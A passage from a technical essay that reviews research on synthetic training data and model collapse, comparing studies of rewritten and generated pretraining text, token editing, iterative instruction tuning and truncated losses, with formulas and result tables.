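Kang and colleagues describe their evidence on collapse in a single round of training as mixed. Rewritten text did not degrade the models at any scale they consider foreseeable, which contradicts the prediction that even a tiny share of synthetic text does harm. But they think the results for textbook-style synthetic text do follow the pattern that collapse theory predicts.

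The second conclusion is doubtful. In the theory, a fixed share of fakes can help when data are scarce and hurts when data are plentiful. But the textbooks hurt most at small budgets, and a one-third share of them helped at larger budgets. One possible reason is that textbook tokens displace web tokens when the model still has the most to learn from web text.

They also fitted a scaling law to the losses,

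L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain with both unlimited. The fitted E was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone, and lowest for 33% article rewrites. Simpler versions of the law predicted the losses of the largest runs to within half a percent. But E lies far outside the range of the experiments, so its ranking is much less certain than those predictions.

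If the ranking is right, a fixed share of fakes improves even the limit, which the earlier theorems seem to rule out. But those theorems assume that the real training samples come from the target. Here they came from an unfiltered web crawl, while the test texts were mostly edited prose, so the real samples are also biased.

To see what this changes, let u be the error of a model trained on unlimited web text and v the error of one trained on unlimited synthetic text, both as vectors. When errors average as they do for a mean, the mixture's error is (1 − φ)u + φv. If u and v are perpendicular, meaning that the two kinds of text go wrong in unrelated ways, the squared error is

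(1 − φ)²|u|² + φ²|v|²,

which is smallest at φ = |u|²/(|u|² + |v|²). Suppose the squared error of the synthetic text is twice that of the web text. The best share is then one third, and the mixture's squared error is a third lower than that of web text alone. The regression floor of φ²c² is the special case u = 0, in which the best share is zero.

This account is simplified, and Kang and colleagues' own analysis complicates it. The web crawl was closer to the test texts in word frequency than any synthetic set was. If the synthetic text corrects a bias, the bias must lie in something other than word frequency, such as coherence or leftover page clutter.

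### A study with the opposite result

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic text makes pretraining worse. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 237-million-parameter OLMo, an open language model, on 50 billion tokens each. The human text came from Dolma, a curated collection, and the synthetic text from Cosmopedia, which Mixtral-8x7B generated from prompts. The table gives GPT-2's perplexity on three kinds of human text (lower is better) and its average score on seven tasks (higher is better).

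| φ | Wikipedia | Research papers | European Parliament proceedings | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.3 | 22.3 | 30.7 | 41.7 |
| 0.25 | 25.9 | 21.9 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 | 27.6 | 22.5 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| 0.75 | 30.7 | 24.4 | 56.3 | 41.2 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 35.6 | 129.8 | 40.3 |

Most of the damage appears in the last step, when the remaining human text is removed. The damage is greatest on the parliamentary proceedings, probably because they are in many languages and Cosmopedia is in English.

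The mixture itself explains little of the rise in loss at intermediate shares. Training on half synthetic text adds at most 0.69 nats per document by the earlier bound of −log(1 − φ), or about 0.0014 nats per token for a 500-token document. The measured rise on Wikipedia at φ = 0.5 is 0.126 nats per token, about 90 times as much. The rest must come from the small model's limited capacity and from training on less human text, since 25 billion of its 50 billion tokens are synthetic. As in the GPT-2 experiment on machine-written children's stories, adding synthetic text also meant removing real text.

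Kang and colleagues' synthetic textbooks resemble Cosmopedia, and they also found that small models do best with very little of this text. Zhu and colleagues tested no synthetic share below 25%, while Kang and colleagues often found that the best share at small scale was under 5%. The studies also used different natural text, and curated text has a smaller error u than an unfiltered crawl, which lowers the best synthetic share in the formula above. Kang and colleagues' strongest gains came from rewritten pages, which Zhu and colleagues' mixtures did not include. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

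### What the generator has to supply

A document can be split into its content, c, and its wording, s. The divergence between real and generated documents then splits into two parts:

KL(p* ‖ g) = KL(p*(c) ‖ g(c)) + E[KL(p*(s | c) ‖ g(s | c))],

where the average in the second part is over real content. A generator that rewrites pages faithfully takes its content from the pages, so the first part is no larger than it was for the pages themselves. Only the wording changes. A generator that writes freely has to supply the content too, so anything it never learned, or rarely mentions, is missing from its output.

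Free writing therefore has a cutoff like the one in the memorizer model, but rewriting does not, because a page about a rare subject yields a rewrite about that subject. The mixture formulas assume that fakes are independent draws from g, which is not true of rewrites because each is tied to a real document. Sharpened sampling also matters less for rewrites. Kang and colleagues generated text at temperature 0.7 and excluded the least likely words, which mainly narrows the wording of a rewrite but can also narrow the choice of facts in free writing.

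Zhu and colleagues measured the narrowing in Cosmopedia. Perplexities under the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached only about 14 for the synthetic texts but more than 100 for human texts. They then tried selecting the synthetic texts whose word patterns best matched human text. Selection cannot add content that the generator never wrote, and models trained on the selected texts did no better.

If a rewriting model takes its content from the source text, it should need little knowledge of its own, and studies of rewriter size support this. Kang and colleagues got better results from a Llama 3 rewriter with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports average task scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% for rewriters with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In free generation,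 according to the paper, quality depends heavily on the generator's size because the generator supplies the knowledge.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found an even lower threshold. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half web text and half rewrites, and averaged their scores on twelve tasks. The average was 15.3 with rewrites by the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 14.8 with rewrites by the 27-billion version. The type of rewrite mattered more. The 15.3 came from turning pages into worked maths problems, while paraphrasing them in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1. Among the existing datasets they compared, two collections of rewritten pages scored about 13.5, close to the 13.8 of the best filtered web collection, and Cosmopedia scored 10.3.

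### Test loss and task scores

Niklaus et al. and *BeyondWeb* report task scores, while Kang et al. report loss, and the two measures don't always change together. A lower loss on a set of texts means the model is closer to their distribution. A multiple-choice score depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. A model can therefore assign much less probability to natural text without changing many of these rankings.

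In the GPT-2 results above, perplexity on Wikipedia nearly doubled between φ = 0 and φ = 1, but the average task score fell by only 1.4 points. The model trained only on synthetic text scored higher on one set of school science questions (46.3% compared with 44.4%), perhaps because textbook-style writing suits such questions. A developer who looked only at task scores could miss how far the model had moved from natural text.

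Yang's Stanford thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), studied a model that learns from a fixed set of real documents to write new ones, without help from any existing chatbot. With a trillion training tokens, the best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 25% for one with 6 billion. Perplexity kept falling as the share rose further, but most question-answering scores had already peaked.

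Because this synthetic text is generated from the developer's own data, it can only help the model learn more from its real documents, as generated images did for some classifiers. The best share of synthetic text rose with model size in Yang's experiments, whereas larger models in the Meta study tolerated less of it. The two trends may not be comparable, because real text was limited in Yang's experiments, so synthetic text replaced further repetitions of the same documents rather than new web pages.

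### Editing tokens of human text

Zhu and colleagues proposed a method that stays much closer to human text. Llama 3 calculates the probability of each token in a human document given the tokens before it. If that probability is at least 99%, the method redraws the token from the model's eight most likely candidates. Otherwise, it leaves the token unchanged.

For linear regression, they derive a bound of twice the error of the first fit, however many rounds of editing follow, if no label is edited more than once. This factor is too low because the proof mistakenly treats the fitted model's error as if it were the noise in the original labels. When the model estimates a mean, relabelling half of the samples in one round and the other half in the next gives 2.7 times the squared error of the first fit. If the edits are spread over many rounds, the factor approaches 2e − 1, or about 4.4. The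 error is still bounded, because each label is edited at most once.

In practice the method changes very little of the text, because it redraws tokens using the model's own probabilities and at least 99% of them come out the same. In the biomedical collection that Zhu and colleagues analysed, 27% of tokens had a probability above 90%, so editing altered fewer than 0.3% of all tokens. With so few changes, it is unsurprising that the edited text causes no collapse.

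The reported gains are harder to explain. Editing the biomedical text used to continue training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model raised its average task score from 38.8 to 40.9. But in a separate comparison of thresholds, apparently in the same setting, the 99% threshold scored 38.7, and the gap between that score and 40.9 is as large as the reported gain. Other researchers later compared edited and human data for instruction tuning and found almost no difference. Two of the five models had identical scores with either kind of data on all four benchmarks.

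### Repeated instruction tuning

That comparison comes from Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is a later stage of training, in which a model learns from examples of tasks with good answers. In each of five rounds, the model wrote new questions, an outside model (gpt-5-mini) checked and standardised the answers, and the researchers added the results to all earlier data. They then tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the whole pool.

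They used five open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Training data | Average score after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None (the initial model) | 43.5 |
| Human examples only | 44.6 |
| Human examples plus questions from a standard self-generation method | 43.9 |
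| Human examples plus questions from the researchers' method, KITE | 45.2 |

With the standard method, all five models ended up performing worse than with human data alone. The effect also varied by skill, which the average does not show. Luo and colleagues divided school maths problems by the skills they require and estimated the model's command of each skill. Accumulated synthetic data improved some skills that were already strong, such as solving problems about money, and worsened some that were already weak, such as algebra. A model that writes its own exercises tends to repeat what it does well, so each round distorts the data in the same direction. A language model assigned the skills to the problems and no expert checked the assignments, so these estimates are rough.

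To counter this tendency, KITE writes questions that target the estimated weaknesses, raises the chance of less likely words, and keeps the questions on which the model's plausible answers moderately disagree. For each of the five models, it beat human data alone by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 points. In a longer run with one model, scores rose through nine rounds by smaller and smaller amounts.

The small models get knowledge they lack from gpt-5-mini, so this loop is not closed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that using its answers is partly distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's output. But the standard method had the same help with answers and still fell short, so the choice of questions clearly matters. Luo and colleagues also ran a version of KITE on Wikipedia text. With it, perplexity stayed stable over five generations, whereas with ordinary high-temperature sampling it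 rose steadily, as in the runs of Shumailov and co-authors.

### Ignoring confident predictions

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. According to Parker, a new training method lets models tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times higher before they collapse. The method and the figure match those in *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

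Language models tend to assign high probability to text they generated themselves. Truncated cross-entropy therefore sets the loss to zero for every token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, usually 90%. The developer does not need to know which documents are synthetic.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters in six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated all the earlier data, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The human-written share of the training data fell from 100% to about a sixth.

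The figure of 2.3 is a ratio of numbers of regeneration rounds, not of fake shares. It comes from a test of facts in the first portion of the data, which the models regenerated at every stage. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the researchers counted a model as having failed once its accuracy dropped below 75%. This happened between the first and second regeneration with the ordinary loss, and after three with the truncated loss. The paper's conclusion gives the ratio as 1.7. A ratio of 2.3 between shares could not hold in general, since 2.3 times a fake share of 50% would be more than 100%.

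The truncated loss also helped without any synthetic text. For Llama on Wikipedia articles, it raised the average score from 65.9% to 67.8% at the first stage, when all the data were real, and from 59.4% to 61.1% at the last stage. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have little to do with synthetic text.

The new loss has its own bias, which makes the model too uncertain about predictable words. If a token is correct 99% of the time in some context, the correct cases no longer count towards the loss once the model's estimate passes 90%. The 1% of exceptions then push the estimate back down, so it stays near 90%. In a training loop whose sampling favours likely words, this bias widens the distribution and can offset the narrowing from sampling, but the two effects have to match. In the researchers' bell curve simulation, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, but with 0.80 the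 variance could grow without limit.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar effect for focal loss, a related method that gives confident predictions less weight instead of none. A model trained on its own output with this loss became underconfident, and adjusting a single sampling temperature largely corrected the underconfidence. Changing the model's confidence this way does not restore facts lost in earlier rounds.

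### Synthetic shares in released models

Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues report that the makers of the Nemotron-CC dataset rewrote two trillion tokens of web text, and that several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues also released 486 billion tokens of rewritten web pages.

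Such counts do not determine φ. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, 300 billion synthetic tokens make up 3% if the model reads them once and 30% if it reads them ten times. Repetition also breaks another of the theorems' assumptions, that every fake is a new draw. Reading the same text ten times increases its influence but does not reduce its sampling error. The counts also leave out machine-written pages in the web data. Pew estimated that such pages made up about a tenth of English pages in 2026.

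A single synthetic share also doesn't specify when in training the synthetic text is used. Kang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 4, whose developers described a separate stage of training on synthetic reasoning data between initial pretraining and reinforcement learning. The mixture formulas, however, assume one shuffled pool. In Li and Zou's regression model, the last samples have the most influence, so two models trained with the same overall φ can differ greatly.
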